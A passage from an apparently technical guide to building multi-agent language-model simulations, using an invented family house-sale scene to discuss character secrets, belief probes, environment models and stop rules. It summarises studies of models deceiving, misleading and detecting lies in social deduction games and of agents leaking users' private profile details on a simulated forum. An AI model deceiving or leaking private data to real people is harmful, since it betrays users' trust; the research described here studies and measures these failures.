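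This is a good reason to mention Ben's wishes when describing the scene, but not a reason to give his written thoughts special authority. Carla's actor model never sees those thoughts. It responds to what it can infer about Ben from his speech and actions, and a reader could explain most of the scene the same way if every thought were deleted.

Once a thought is in Ben's history, it can influence his later messages, because the history is part of the model's input when it writes them. The thought also shows what the model is likely to generate for a man in Ben's position.

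### Ben feels guilty and carries on

Suppose that at turn 8 Ben thinks, "I feel terrible about lying to them." In his next five messages, he presses for a sale, offers to phone the agents and changes the subject whenever the desk comes up. The researcher then reruns the scene from the same point without private thoughts, and Ben's five messages are identical.

The guilt had no effect on these five messages in this run, but it might still have made a confession more likely. Suppose the guilty thought raises the chance that Ben confesses in his next message from 2% to 10%. If the software always picks the most likely continuation, the runs with and without the thought will look identical. If it samples a hundred continuations of each, Ben will confess in about ten with the thought and about two without it.

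The content of the thought needs a test of its own, so the researcher should sample four versions of turn 8:

- the guilty thought
- no thought
- a thought of the same length about how cold the room is
- the thought that his sisters would have done the same to him.

If the guilty thought and the thought about the cold room both make Ben less talkative, the effect comes from having a thought rather than from guilt. If Ben confesses more often after the guilty thought than after any of the others, its content is influencing him. Even then, the measured effect is best treated as an upper limit, because text editing overstated the effect in Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's experiment.

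The researcher can also keep the guilty thought and change the motive. If Ben stops pressing for a sale once his motive no longer mentions a deposit, the motive was driving him directly. *Position* (2026) describes a related test for model reasoning, which changes the factor given as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the behaviour changes too. If Ben thinks he is keeping quiet only because Ana looks exhausted, the researcher can make Ana look rested and see whether he speaks up.

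If none of this changes Ben's behaviour, reporting that he pressed for the sale "despite his guilt" would misleadingly suggest that he struggled with it. The scene may still be believable, since real people also feel guilty and carry on. The researcher can also sample turn 8 a hundred times to estimate how likely the model is to give such a man each feeling. Ben might feel guilty in 70 samples, afraid of being caught in 20 and annoyed with Carla in ten. The guilty thought also stays in his history, so it could still affect his answer at turn 15, when Ana asks him whether there is anything he wants to tell them.

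## Whether characters keep secrets and detect those of others

When Ana asks Ben at turn 15 whether there is anything he wants to tell them, masking no longer protects his secret. The software has kept the deposit out of his sisters' prompts, but it is in Ben's own prompt, so the actor model can write it into his answer. Whether the secret stays hidden now depends on three abilities. Let *q* be the probability that a listener assigns to the true secret.

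- *Withholding* means speaking and acting so that *q* stays about where it was.
- *Misleading* means making a listener more confident of something false.
- *Inferring* means raising *q* by drawing conclusions from what others say and do, when nobody has stated the secret.

At turn 5, Ben misleads his sisters by saying the key went missing, but his hand goes to his pocket, so he fails to withhold the secret. Ana infers something from the movement. If the deposit never comes up in a run, Ben may have been careful or his sisters may have been inattentive, so a count of exposed secrets doesn't measure any of these abilities on its own.

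### Giving the word away in Chameleon

The party game Chameleon tests whether players can keep secrets and detect those of others. Everyone sees a list of possible words, and everyone except the Chameleon knows which one is secret. The other players don't know who the Chameleon is. Each player gives a one-word clue, then everyone votes on who the Chameleon is. The Chameleon wins by escaping the vote or, failing that, by guessing the word. The others therefore need clues that show they know the word without revealing it.

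*Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2025) reports 100 games with four GPT-5 players and 16 possible words. The players who knew the word caught the Chameleon, the one player who didn't, in 64 games. They still lost all 100, because a caught Chameleon wins by guessing the word and always did so. They could have won about 23% of games by agreeing to give meaningless clues and all vote for the same seat (a 1/4 chance of catching the Chameleon times a 15/16 chance that it guesses wrong). Shown only one clue from the other players, a GPT-4.1 Chameleon guessed correctly about 85% of the time.

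With Llama 3.1 70B, telling the players to be cryptic reduced how often caught Chameleons guessed the word from 86% to 68%, but it also reduced how often the team caught the Chameleon, from 44% of games to 22%. The team won 7% of games, up from 6%.

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models on 22 games, including a version of Chameleon with a discussion between the clues and the vote. Five of the ten gave the secret word itself as a clue, and the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, did so in every game. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never did, but they named the word during the discussion in 70% and 96% of their games. In one game, GPT-5-mini players hinted at rugby with "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and then one of them explained that all four clues pointed to rugby. Chameleons who were caught guessed the word correctly in 63% of games where someone had named it in discussion and in 15%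 of games where nobody had.

That 15% is far below the rates Karabag and colleagues found for guessing from clues alone, probably in part because most of the ten models are small and guess badly.

He and colleagues attribute the slips to the discussion, in which players are asked to justify their suspicions. Ben faces a similar demand when Carla asks why they have to decide tonight, since the real reason is the buyer. The players' prompt also didn't mention that the Chameleon would read their messages, although the rules listed the Chameleon among the speakers. To test Ben's discretion fairly, a designer should tell him who is listening.

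Across the ten models, those that were better at keeping the word out of their clues also tended to score higher on FANToM, a test of tracking what the people in a conversation know and believe (correlation 0.85). The correlations with two tests of general knowledge and reasoning were weaker, at 0.34 to 0.51. FANToM may therefore be a better guide than the general tests for choosing an actor model for Ben, though ten models are a small sample.

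### Finding the hidden opponent

Six of the games in *SOCIALGYM* have hidden roles. In at least one of them, nine of the ten models (all but GPT-4o) showed no reliable advantage over random choice when they tried to identify an opponent. "No reliable advantage" means that the 95% confidence interval includes the chance rate, so it doesn't prove that a model was guessing. The table gives the percentage of votes that went to a hidden opponent in three of the games.

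| Model | Werewolf | Chameleon | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 77 | 82 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 57 | 48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63 | 24 | 48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16 | 20 | 75 |
| Random choice | 39–43 | 25 | 25 |

GPT-5-mini is among the nine only because of Insider, a game in which players find a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions while one of them, the Insider, already knows it. GPT-5-mini's teams ask good questions and find the word together, so a correct guess doesn't expose the Insider. Qwen3-1.7B's teams ask such poor questions that the Insider usually has to say the word, which makes the Insider easy to identify. The 75% in the table therefore reflects the Insider's inability to withhold the word more than any skill at inferring who the Insider is.

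The small models fail much more broadly. Qwen2.5-3B had no reliable advantage in any of the six games. The strongest models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are little evidence about the best models of late 2026.

Models that detect opponents well depend heavily on what other players say. When He and colleagues removed the discussion from Werewolf, the Seer could no longer tell anyone what it had found out, and villagers played by GPT-5-mini won 30% of games instead of 96%.

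Agents successfully misled others less often. In Undercover, most players describe one word and a minority describe a similar one, but nobody knows which group they are in. Only GPT-5-mini worked out that it was in the minority and switched to describing the other word. In one game, it had "microscope" and the majority had "telescope". After hearing a remark about observatories, it said that it would use its object to study distant things in the sky. Players who switched went out in the first round 19% of the time, compared with 37% for those who kept describing their own word.

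### Measuring lies and suspicion separately

*WOLF*, the Werewolf benchmark from Agarwal and colleagues, measures both deception and its detection for every statement. The speaker privately labels the statement as honest or as deception by omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. Every other player privately says whether the statement seems deceptive and rates its suspicion from 0 to 1.

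The design is useful, but the results are hard to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues report that Werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns, yet in their breakdown by role, 56 of the Werewolves' 74 statements (76%) are deceptive. Villagers, who have little reason to lie, labelled 107 of their own 150 statements deceptive. The speakers apparently counted ordinary caution as deception.

When listeners called a statement deceptive, they were right 72% of the time, and they caught 48% of the deceptive statements. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the listeners were cautious but accurate, but random accusations would have been right about 69% of the time, because speakers had labelled 69.4% of all statements deceptive. The suspicion ratings were also only slightly better than chance at ranking deceptive statements above honest ones (0.55 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance).

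Characters who withhold information can draw more suspicion than those who lie. The Doctor, who is on the villagers' side but has reason to hide that role, drew an average suspicion of 60.8%, compared with 53.3% for the Werewolves. Listeners also flagged 57.5% of omissions but only 40.1% of fabrications, despite the claim in the paper's discussion that omissions go unnoticed more easily. In the house sale, a researcher can avoid the problem of self-labelling by comparing Ben's statements with his written motive.

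### Giving characters a record of their suspicions

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, took part of the inferring out of the language model. In their nine-player Werewolf, a separate program estimates the probability of each role for each player, using only what the observing player may know. Every event changes the estimate by a fixed rule:

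logit(new probability) = logit(old probability) + weight × direction × credibility

Here logit(*p*) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the direction is positive or negative, and the credibility depends on how much the observer trusts the source. Suppose Carla thinks there is a 20% chance that Ben is hiding something, and Ana says she saw him pocket a key. With a weight of 1 and a credibility of 0.8, Carla's estimate rises to 36%. If she hardly trusts Ana and the credibility is 0.2, her estimate rises only to 23%.

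In 200 pairs of games with the same random seeds, the villagers' side won 20.5% without these estimates and 39.0% when all players could see their own. Better inference by the villagers doesn't explain the other results well. Players' actions matched their top suspect only 21% of the time. The villagers' side won 25.3% of games when only it saw the estimates and 31.3% when only the werewolves did. Each of these two conditions had 150 games and a margin of error of about 7 points, so the difference between them may be noise. Gao and colleagues leave the cause of the increase open.

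A stronger instruction to follow the top suspect raised agreement only from 25% to 28% and didn't improve the win rate. Many of the estimates were nearly equal across suspects, so following them strictly might not have helped.

The experiment shows that putting a list of suspicions in a character's prompt may change how the game plays out, so a researcher who only wants to know what Carla believes should keep the list out of her prompt.

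### Secrets on a simulated social network

*Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) studied agents that were just talking, rather than playing a game in which characters have a reason to hide things. Each of the 2,533 agents had a private profile of an invented human user, with about 97 details on matters such as health, money and work. The agents posted on a Reddit-like forum for 25 simulated days. A judge model found private information in about 2,500 of the roughly 111,000 posts and replies, a little over 2%.

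In a further experiment, one agent at a time browsed a frozen copy of the forum and wrote posts. Four of the five versions contained planted posts in which other agents shared details about their users. Priyanshu and colleagues report that violations across OpenAI models rose from 19.95% in a single-turn test to 45.30% in this social setting, and that leakage stayed above 37.8% even with privacy instructions.

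The single-turn figure comes from the benchmark that Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) describe in *CIMemories*. The two tests differ in more than the social setting:

| | Single-turn test | Forum test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write one message, such as an email to a landlord | Browse and post, with up to 50 actions |
| What counts as a violation | Revealing a detail labelled inappropriate for that task | Revealing information in any of ten private areas |
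| What the test counts | Details from the profile | Posts and replies |
| Other agents' disclosures | None | Ordinary posts, and planted ones in four of the five versions |

The forum test could count it as a violation when an agent names its user's employer in a forum for introductions, even if the remark is normal there. Priyanshu and colleagues call their counts an upper bound and don't show how they calculated the 45.30%. The increase may be real, but this comparison can't establish that social interaction caused it. A fair test would use the same details, labels and judge model in both settings and vary only whether other agents' messages are present.

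Privacy instructions also varied widely in effect, reducing GPT-5's leaking posts from 2,296 to 482 but GPT-4o's only from 2,624 to 2,102. Fine-tuning a model for helpfulness can make it worse at judging which details belong in a task, according to *Privacy Collapse* (2026). For example, it might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

On the original forum, 1.8% of replies leaked, but the rate was 12.8% after a leaking reply and 1.6% after a clean one. Priyanshu and colleagues conclude that leakage is contagious. But the rate also varied by topic, from under 2% in some communities to over 16% in introductions. If 8% of replies were in threads where 16% leak, the rest were in threads where 0.6% leak, and no agent influenced any other, replies would still leak 11.4% of the time after a leak and 1.7% otherwise, because leaks would cluster in the same threads. Comparing replies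 within one community would be a better test of contagion.

Even a low leak rate adds up over a scene. If each of Ben's messages has a 1.8% chance of revealing the deposit, he has a 12% chance of revealing it within seven messages. At 12.8% per message, the chance rises to 62%.

### Facts that nobody mentions

Models that reveal too much in Chameleon often fail to share enough when a group needs to pool what it knows. Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks, which *Consilience* (2026) traces to Stasser and Titus in 1985. The 65 group decisions from Li and colleagues are hidden-profile tasks in which the shared facts favour a wrong option.

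In one of them, four agents must choose where to evacuate. All four know that:

- West City has hotels and supplies and lies across a bridge.
- East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel.
- North Hill has only a school without privacy, and a mudslide blocks the walking trails to it.

Four agents must choose between a bridge, a tunnel and the driveway to North Hill, and North Hill looks like the worst choice from the information they share. Each agent also knows one private fact. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, and the second that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. No single fact is enough to rule out a route, but the first two together rule out the bridge and the other two rule out the tunnel, which leaves North Hill.

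Most groups of agents got these tasks wrong, and longer discussions did not reliably help. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right 23.3% of the time after 15 rounds of discussion but 13.3% after 20. Telling the agents to share all their information raised accuracy to 46.7%. Larger groups also gained less from discussion, which added 35 percentage points with three agents and less than one with seven, although the tasks differed.

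A short procedure helped much more. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Then all the agents summarised the evidence and voted. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0%. The procedure is good for solving problems, but it would make a family argument less realistic, because relatives rarely take turns presenting evidence against the option they prefer.

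Li and colleagues attribute the failure to agents not sharing facts, since groups did well once every agent had to disclose everything. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) finds that disclosing evidence and using it are two separate points where groups can fail. These findings are compatible because the newer experiment limits what the group can remember after the discussion, so a fact can be mentioned without affecting the decision. Its decision model also gives more weight to facts that more members hold.

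An agent may also keep its disagreement to itself. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) detects this by asking each agent in every discussion round for a private estimate, a public answer and the document it wants to share, if any. If the private estimate is right and the public answer is wrong, the agent reached the right conclusion but didn't share it.

Models reveal a secret word but withhold a vital fact about a dam, plausibly because they respond to what the conversation calls for and pay too little attention to who needs to know what. Players in Chameleon have to explain their suspicions, and the secret word is part of the explanation. Nobody in the evacuation group asks about a dam. Ben may similarly keep his deposit secret for ten turns, then reveal it as soon as Carla asks a direct question.

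### What leakage does to a negotiation

Leaked secrets can change the outcome of a simulation even if the characters' motives stay the same. Suppose the siblings agree to sell in 70% of runs where the deposit stays secret and in 10% of runs where it comes out. An actor model that leaks the secret in 10% of runs will produce a sale in 64% of runs, while one that leaks it in 60% will produce a sale in 34%. A researcher who looks only at the votes might conclude that the sisters are more stubborn under the leakier model, though they behave the same way under both models when they have the same information.

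Dropping the runs with leaks does not fully solve this. The remaining runs may be those in which nobody pressed Ben, so they would make the family look gentler than it does across all runs. Running two more versions of the scene works better. In one, all three siblings know about the deposit from the start, and in the other there is no deposit. The results show how much the information itself affects the vote.

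An offer can also reveal a secret without mentioning it. In Sheriff of Nottingham, another of the *SOCIALGYM* games, merchants may smuggle goods past an inspector and offer a bribe to avoid a search. GPT-5-mini carried contraband in 97% of the bags for which it offered a bribe and in none of the others. Yet inspectors searched bribed bags about as often as the rest (53% against 55%). Their actions alone do not show whether they missed the pattern or understood it and preferred the bribe, which paid more on average than a search.

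### Asking the other characters what they believe

A belief probe can separate these possibilities. After each turn of the house sale, the researcher does the following:

1. Copy Carla's view of the history into a separate call.
2. Ask her to divide 100% among fixed explanations for Ben's hurry, such as debts, a deal with a buyer, tiredness, or no special reason.
3. Store the answer where no character can read it, and continue the scene from the original history.
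4. Put the same question to a strong model that reads only the public record and plays nobody.

The researcher repeats this for Ana. The outside reader's estimate measures how much Ben has given away, and Carla's measures how much she has inferred. If Carla becomes more confident that Ben has debts, he has misled her. If the estimates jump after a message from the environment model, that model has revealed the secret.

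Listing possible explanations may make Ben look suspicious, so the probe also needs runs in which his motive is harmless. If Carla assigns 15% to the buyer explanation in those runs too, the same figure in the real scene is not evidence of a leak.

The readings might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| After turn | What Ben has just said | Outside reader: deal with a buyer | Carla: deal with a buyer |
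|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Nothing new; he lays his car keys on the table | 15% | 12% |
| 9 | Buyers do not wait for ever | 35% | 14% |
| 11 | He could still withdraw his offer | 85% | 20% |

If Carla votes to sell at turn 14, the votes and the transcript suggest that Ben kept his secret. But the probe shows that he revealed it at turn 11, when he mentioned a particular man and an existing offer, and that the model playing Carla missed it. If a more attentive model had played Carla, the same words could have led to a quarrel about the deposit.

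## The environment model that decides what actions bring about

Carla could also find out about the deposit by getting into the desk, even if Ben lets nothing slip. The receipt is in the locked top drawer, and she has known since turn 4 that there is paper inside. The environment model determines whether she reaches it.

A conversation that consists only of talk hardly needs one. When Ana proposes letting the house for a year, the proposal exists as soon as she has made it. But a drawer doesn't open just because Carla's message says so. Once characters act, the environment model has three functions:

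- *Updating the state of the world.* From the current state *s*ₜ and an attempted action *a*ₜ, it works out the next state *s*ₜ₊₁.
- *Deciding what each character perceives.* From the new state, it works out a separate observation *o*ₓ for each character *x*. Ben sees Carla force the drawer, while Ana, who is in the kitchen, only hears wood crack.
- *Voicing people nobody plays.* If Carla phones an estate agent, the environment model answers.

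Designers can give each function to a language model, to ordinary code or to a mixture of both.

### The environment as one more role

CoSER handles all three functions with one kind of message. Wang and colleagues let the selector call the environment as it would a character, and add the environment's narration to the history that every character reads. This is simple to build, but the state of the world exists only as text, and all characters perceive the same things. A character's action also enters the history before any model has decided whether it succeeds. If Carla writes that the drawer springs open and the selector then names Ana, Ana's actor model will probably treat the open drawer as a fact. The environment model can correct this only when it gets a turn, and by then the sisters may already be discussing what they found.

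Wang and colleagues also trained the CoSER models to play the environment, using environment messages from the novels. In a novel, a lock tends to open when the plot requires it, so a model trained this way may let Carla's actions succeed too often.

### Attempts and outcomes in Concordia

Concordia, the Google DeepMind library, separates what a character attempts from what happens. Its environment model is a *game master*, named after the referee in tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons. The game master keeps the state of the world consistent, tells characters what they can observe, decides what their actions do, and resolves conflicts between actions (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023, *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*).

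The game master answers each attempt with an *event statement*, a plain English sentence that records what actually happened. It also maintains *grounded variables*, facts the software tracks, such as money, possessions or votes. If a character tries to pay more than it has, the game master can refuse the payment and tell the character the action was invalid.

In the 2025 redesign by Vezhnevets and colleagues, the game master and the characters are all entities built from components. A component is a reusable module that handles one aspect of an entity, such as its memory or goals, and can combine code with language model calls. The software makes two main calls on each entity. *Observe* gives it new information, and *act* requests one action from it. During *act*, any number of context components supply information, and a single acting component uses all of it to produce the action.

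Suppose Carla wants to force the drawer with their mother's letter opener. In the order that the 2023 version uses, the attempt goes through these steps:

1. The game master's components update their records and send Carla only the parts she may know. She learns that she is at the desk and that the drawer is locked, but not that the key is in Ben's jacket.
2. The software calls *act* on Carla. Her components supply her memories, her doubts about Ben and her wish to see the papers. The result is "Carla tries to lever the drawer open with the letter opener."
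3. The game master's components receive the attempt and can prepare for it, for instance by looking up how strong the lock is.
4. The game master reads the components' records, reasons in several steps and writes the event statement: "The letter opener bends, and the drawer stays locked."
5. The components update again. One of them notes the bent letter opener, and another works out who noticed the event and calls *observe* on those characters.
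6. If any component signals that the scene is over, the run stops. Otherwise, the next character acts.

A character who did not notice the event receives no description of it. Concordia can therefore represent the secret action that CoSER's format cannot, in which Ben pushes the key under a cushion and his sisters' prompts never mention it. But if a language model judges who noticed, it can wrongly decide that Ana did, and she then learns where the key is even though neither she nor Ben did anything to reveal it.

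The redesign offers three engines, which differ in when characters act. In the sequential engine, characters take turns in a fixed order or an order the game master chooses, so the game master can also serve as the selector. The simultaneous engine lets all characters act in the same time step. The asynchronous engine lets each character act at any moment, as people do on social media.

The siblings' discussion suits the sequential engine, but their vote might suit the simultaneous one, because nobody could then change their vote in response to someone else's. That would remove one source of order effects. But simultaneous actions can conflict. If Carla pulls at the drawer while Ben leans on it, the game master has to decide who wins. A designer who doesn't want a language model to make up the outcome can have a component draw a random number, much as tabletop players roll dice.

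In the 2023 version, a component of the game master can also start a second game master to run a conversation, which may include non-player characters. The first game master resumes control when the conversation ends. Carla's phone call to an estate agent could be simulated this way.

### Free narration or a state kept in code

Concordia's designers can let the game master's language model invent freely, hold it to hard-coded rules, or choose something in between. Older systems were at the two ends of this range. Classic text adventures such as Zork had a programmed result for each action they recognised, while later games such as AI Dungeon tried leaving the results to a language model (Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues, *World-State Transformations for Neuro-symbolic Interactive Storytelling*).

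Free narration can handle actions that no designer foresaw, such as Carla threatening to burn the desk, but nothing holds the model to what it wrote earlier. Huang, Li and Fang (2026) point out in *Orchestrated Reality* that a world described only in prose is lost when the session ends, and that contradictions build up because the model can assert any change. They also object to having one prompt narrate the surroundings, voice every character and judge the rules.

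Their own system stores the world in JSON files, a structured text format that people and programs can both read. Separate files describe places, people and ongoing plots. Each turn has four steps:

1. *Plan.* The software collects the part of the state that matters for the action.
2. *Diff.* A model writes the narration and a list of proposed changes to the files.
3. *Validate.* Code checks every proposed change.
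4. *Apply.* The software saves the changes that passed and logs them, so that a researcher can trace how the world reached its present state.

A change δ passes only if it meets three conditions:

Valid(δ) = SchemaOK(δ) ∧ PermOK(δ) ∧ RuleOK(δ)

SchemaOK checks that the change has the right form, PermOK checks that the proposer is allowed to make it, and RuleOK checks that the game's rules permit it. In Huang and colleagues' example, a player walks into a tavern. The player's position is a valid field, players may change their own position, and entering a public tavern needs no special skill, so the software moves the player. Opening the desk drawer would fail the rule check as long as the lock is intact and Carla has no key.

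*CharacterBox* (Wang, Lian and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle course, in which a narrator model keeps a short written record of each character's position and condition, and of the time, place and surroundings. When a character acts, the narrator names the one other character the action affects most, who may respond. The narrator then decides the result and rewrites the record. It is instructed to keep the description of the surroundings the same unless something has physically changed.

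The record makes the narrator less likely to lose track of where people are or who is injured. It cannot stop a false change, because no code checks what the narrator writes. If the narrator mistakenly writes that Carla is holding the receipt, the simulation treats that as true from then on. The design also fits the desk example poorly, since the prompt requires a physical effect on exactly one character. An open drawer would affect both Ben and Ana, mainly through what they see in it.

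The code in Orchestrated Reality blocks false changes if a rule covers them. It does not check the narration, and details without their own field can still drift. In one 24-turn session, a character's missing finger kept switching between the left and right hands. The model also writes the narration together with the proposed changes, so the narration could describe a drawer as open just before the code rejects that change. Writing the narration after the check would be safer.

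There is little evidence so far on how much this system improves a scene. Huang and colleagues report 15 incidents selected from play and informal use by about five testers. They tried comparing the system with simpler ones, but the judge model's scores varied too much for them to report an effect.

Góngora and colleagues tested a similar division of labour with eight players. Players typed whatever they liked. A language model then chose which of three kinds of change should follow (moving an object, opening a blocked place or moving the player), and code checked and carried out the change. In one scenario, a girl has to fetch her turtle from a locked garden. Her mother has the key, and there is a hammer in the room. All eight players succeeded. Some used the key, some broke the lock, and one got in through a window that happened to be in the description. A coded state therefore doesn't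 have to limit players to the solutions the designer planned.

The errors are just as relevant to Carla. In another scenario, the code rejected an object a player had improvised because it was not on the code's list. Carla might have the same problem if she tried a hairpin. The language model also accepted two players' wrong answers to a riddle that guarded a cell, although the right answer was in its prompt. The software's checks missed this mistake because they relied on the model to judge the answers.

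### How accurately models predict changes

Any environment model that keeps a record has to work out everything an action changes. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on this ability, which also matters for the simulated settings researchers use to train and audit AI agents. The test environments are small software systems, such as one that manages an investment fund and one that handles phone logins.

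For each of the 400 test items, the model received the full current state, an action and the code that carries out the action. It had to predict the system's reply and every change to the state. Liu and colleagues ran the code to get the correct answers and counted a predicted state as right only if it matched exactly.

When nothing was supposed to change, the models were right 99% to 100% of the time. On the 300 items where something did change, they were right only 10.0% to 23.0% of the time. Letting them reason before answering barely helped (19.0% to 24.7%). A larger set, with 100 items for each number of changes, shows where the difficulty starts:

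| Changes caused by the action | Worst model, state exactly right | Best model, state exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 100% |
| 1 | 53% | 81% |
| 2 | 22% | 39% |
| 5 | 1% | 6% |
| 7 | 6% | 24% |
| 12 | 0% | 10% |

The improvement at seven changes probably comes from repetitive actions, such as blocking a run of dates in a calendar. Liu and colleagues found this pattern among the large updates that models got right in the original 400 items. They also trained a small model for the task, which scored 45.3% overall, slightly above the best of the seven other models (42.3%). However, it was right on only 2% of the original items with five changes.

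Many of the errors would be hard to notice in a running scene. For four of the models, 50% to 64% of the failures on items with three or more changes came with a perfectly correct reply. In the house sale, the narrator would announce that the drawer has given way, but the narrator's record would still list it as locked, so Ana might find it locked again five turns later.

Some models also rejected actions for false reasons. One item added three wildlife sightings to a database, and the real code accepted them. Three models rejected the sightings for invalid latitudes, although the latitudes were valid, and a fourth labeled the sightings duplicates. A narrator could similarly keep Carla out of the desk for a reason that nobody has established.

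Exact matching understates how well the models would do in a story. In six of the models, 23% to 28% of the failures with three or more changes involved details that the models could not have predicted and a scene does not need, such as the precise time at which the code ran. But the models also received the complete state and the rules, which CoSER's environment model does not. The seven models include GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best models of late 2026 may well do better.

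The benchmark's main limit is that it needs code to supply the right answer. No such code exists for deciding whether a letter opener can open an old lock, or how an estate agent reacts to an odd question. Liu and colleagues say that environments with implicit rules need separate validation. Their results give good reason to distrust a record that only a language model maintains, but they do not provide an error rate for social scenes.

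A researcher can still test such a scene for consistency. After each turn, they can use a separate call to ask the environment model whether the drawer is locked, where the receipt is and who has seen it. Any answer that contradicts the earlier narration is an error, even if nobody knows how strong the lock is.

### Carla writes that she finds the receipt

Suppose that at turn 9, Carla's actor model writes that she opens the locked desk and finds the receipt for Ben's deposit. The message contains both her attempt and its outcome, which the environment model should decide. Her prompt should not mention a receipt, so either the masking has failed or the actor model has guessed what would make a good scene. A guess may also get details wrong, such as giving the deposit as 10,000 euros instead of 5,000.

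| Environment model | What it does | What Ana and Carla know afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant narrator | Describes the drawer sliding open and the receipt with Ben's name on it. | They know about the deposit, perhaps with the wrong amount. |
| Strict narrator | Writes that the drawer does not move, because Carla has no key. | They know only that the drawer is still locked. |
| Coded state | Finds that the lock is intact and the key is in Ben's jacket, rejects the change and reports the failed attempt. | They know only that the drawer is still locked. |

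The strict narrator and the coded state give the same result here, but they may differ when Carla tries again. The narrator is still a language model, so it may let her succeed on the third attempt or when she describes her efforts more vividly. The code applies the same rule every time. If the designer gives the lock a 20% chance of breaking whenever someone forces it, three attempts will open it in 49% of runs (1 − 0.8³). The experimenter can report that number, and readers can judge whether it is reasonable.

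In CoSER, Carla's claim is already in the history when the strict narrator refuses it, so the narrator has to contradict a message that Ben and Ana can read. One remedy is to tell actor models to write only what their characters try to do. A more reliable one is to hold each action back until the environment model has decided its result, then show the other characters that result instead of the original claim.

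The narrator's choice can matter more than anything the siblings say. In the earlier invented example, the siblings agree to sell in 70% of runs where the deposit stays secret and in 10% of runs where it comes out. If Carla claims to find the receipt in half of all runs and nothing else reveals the deposit, they agree to sell in 40% of runs with a compliant narrator and 70% with a strict one, even though the actor models, motives and speaking order are the same. A researcher who doesn't report how the narrator treats such claims could easily attribute the difference to the characters.

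Some prompts explicitly tell the game master to steer the story. *Towards LLM-Agents That Play Dungeons & Dragons Using Iterative Prompting*, by Joshi, Ajmeri and O'Hara, uses Concordia to run fantasy adventures. Its prompt tells the game master to judge whether each action is valid under the rules, keep the world consistent and make the game fun. If a player strays far from the group's shared background, the event statement should try to bring the adventure back on course. That makes sense for a game, but in the house sale the same instruction might keep the drawer shut until the scene needs a climax, which is fine for a Dramatist but not for a Simulationist.

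### A narrator who knows Ben's secret

A narrator can keep the drawer shut and still reveal what Ben is hiding. Suppose it has been told about the key and writes, "The drawer does not move. Something clinks in Ben's jacket." Ben was sitting still, and nobody had asked about his jacket. The narrator included a detail that points to the key when it could have described the rain or the ticking clock.

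A narration can give characters information without leaking a secret. At turn 4, the sound of paper behind the lock told Carla that the drawer was not empty. That is fair, because she would have heard the same sound if the drawer had held old gas bills. The narration should depend on the hidden facts only through what the characters can see and hear:

*P*(*n* | *o*, *s*) = *P*(*n* | *o*)

Here *n* is the narration, *o* is everything the characters in the room can perceive, and *s* is the full state of the world, including the key and the deposit.

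Splitting the work between two calls helps meet this condition. The first call receives the full state, determines what happens and lists what the characters in the room can perceive. The second writes the narration from that list alone, so it can't mention a key that isn't on it. The receipt goes on the list only when the drawer opens. Concordia's components can work in a similar way, since each can show a character only part of its record.

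The call with full access can still put a detail on the list that reveals hidden information, so the result needs the same replay test as the selectors. The experimenter has the narrator describe the same moment a hundred times with the key in Ben's jacket and a hundred times with the key truly lost. If 30 narrations in the first set mention the jacket and two in the second do, the narration is revealing where the key is.

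The environment model can also reveal secrets through characters who have no LLM agent of their own. When Carla phones an estate agent, the environment model writes the estate agent's replies. If the designer has not settled whether the estate agent has heard of Ben's buyer, the model has to decide during the conversation. Because the deposit is in its prompt, it may well have the estate agent mention that Carla's brother has already been in touch. The designer can avoid this by giving the estate agent a profile and a separate model call, as with the siblings. The estate agent then knows about the buyer only if the designer wrote that into the profile before the scene began.

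## How a simulated conversation ends

Carla's phone call to the estate agent could go on indefinitely, because a language model will reply to almost any message, including a goodbye. The software therefore needs a stop rule. *Automated Social Science* (2024), which describes a system that designs and runs social experiments on language models, says it is not obvious how to build even a good one. It adds that human conversations don't always end when people expect or want them to either.

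### Who ends the run

Stop rules differ mainly in who or what makes the decision:

- *A cap.* The software stops the run after a set number of messages or tokens, or after a set time. AutoGen can do all three.
- *The selector.* CoSER's selector can return an end signal instead of a name.
- *A departing character.* In Sotopia, characters can leave, and the run ends when fewer than two remain.
- *Silence.* Sotopia also stops when characters do nothing for more than two turns in a row.
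- *A goal or a vote.* A game of Werewolf ends when one side has won. In the testing tool that DeepEval's *Stopping Logic* describes, a run ends when the conversation has reached an outcome set in advance.
- *An outside judge.* In *Automated Social Science*, a coordinator model that plays nobody reads the transcript after each statement and decides whether the conversation should continue.

Most systems combine several rules. *Agentic Social Strategy Discovery* (2026) reports settings for Sotopia 0.1.5 that add a 20-action cap to the two rules above. Microsoft's AutoGen documentation page *Termination* lists 11 built-in conditions. Developers can join them with OR, which ends the run when the first one occurs, or with AND, which ends it once both have occurred.

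The order of the checks can also matter. DeepEval's tool checks the turn cap first, so if the siblings reached agreement on the last permitted turn, the log could record the run as cut off.

Caps are also hard to compare across papers because "turn" has several meanings. In Sotopia, each action by either character is a turn, so 20 turns are 20 actions in total. In one of the experiments below, a turn is one message from each of two models, so 25 turns are 50 messages. Stating a cap in messages is safer.

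### Stopping too early or too late

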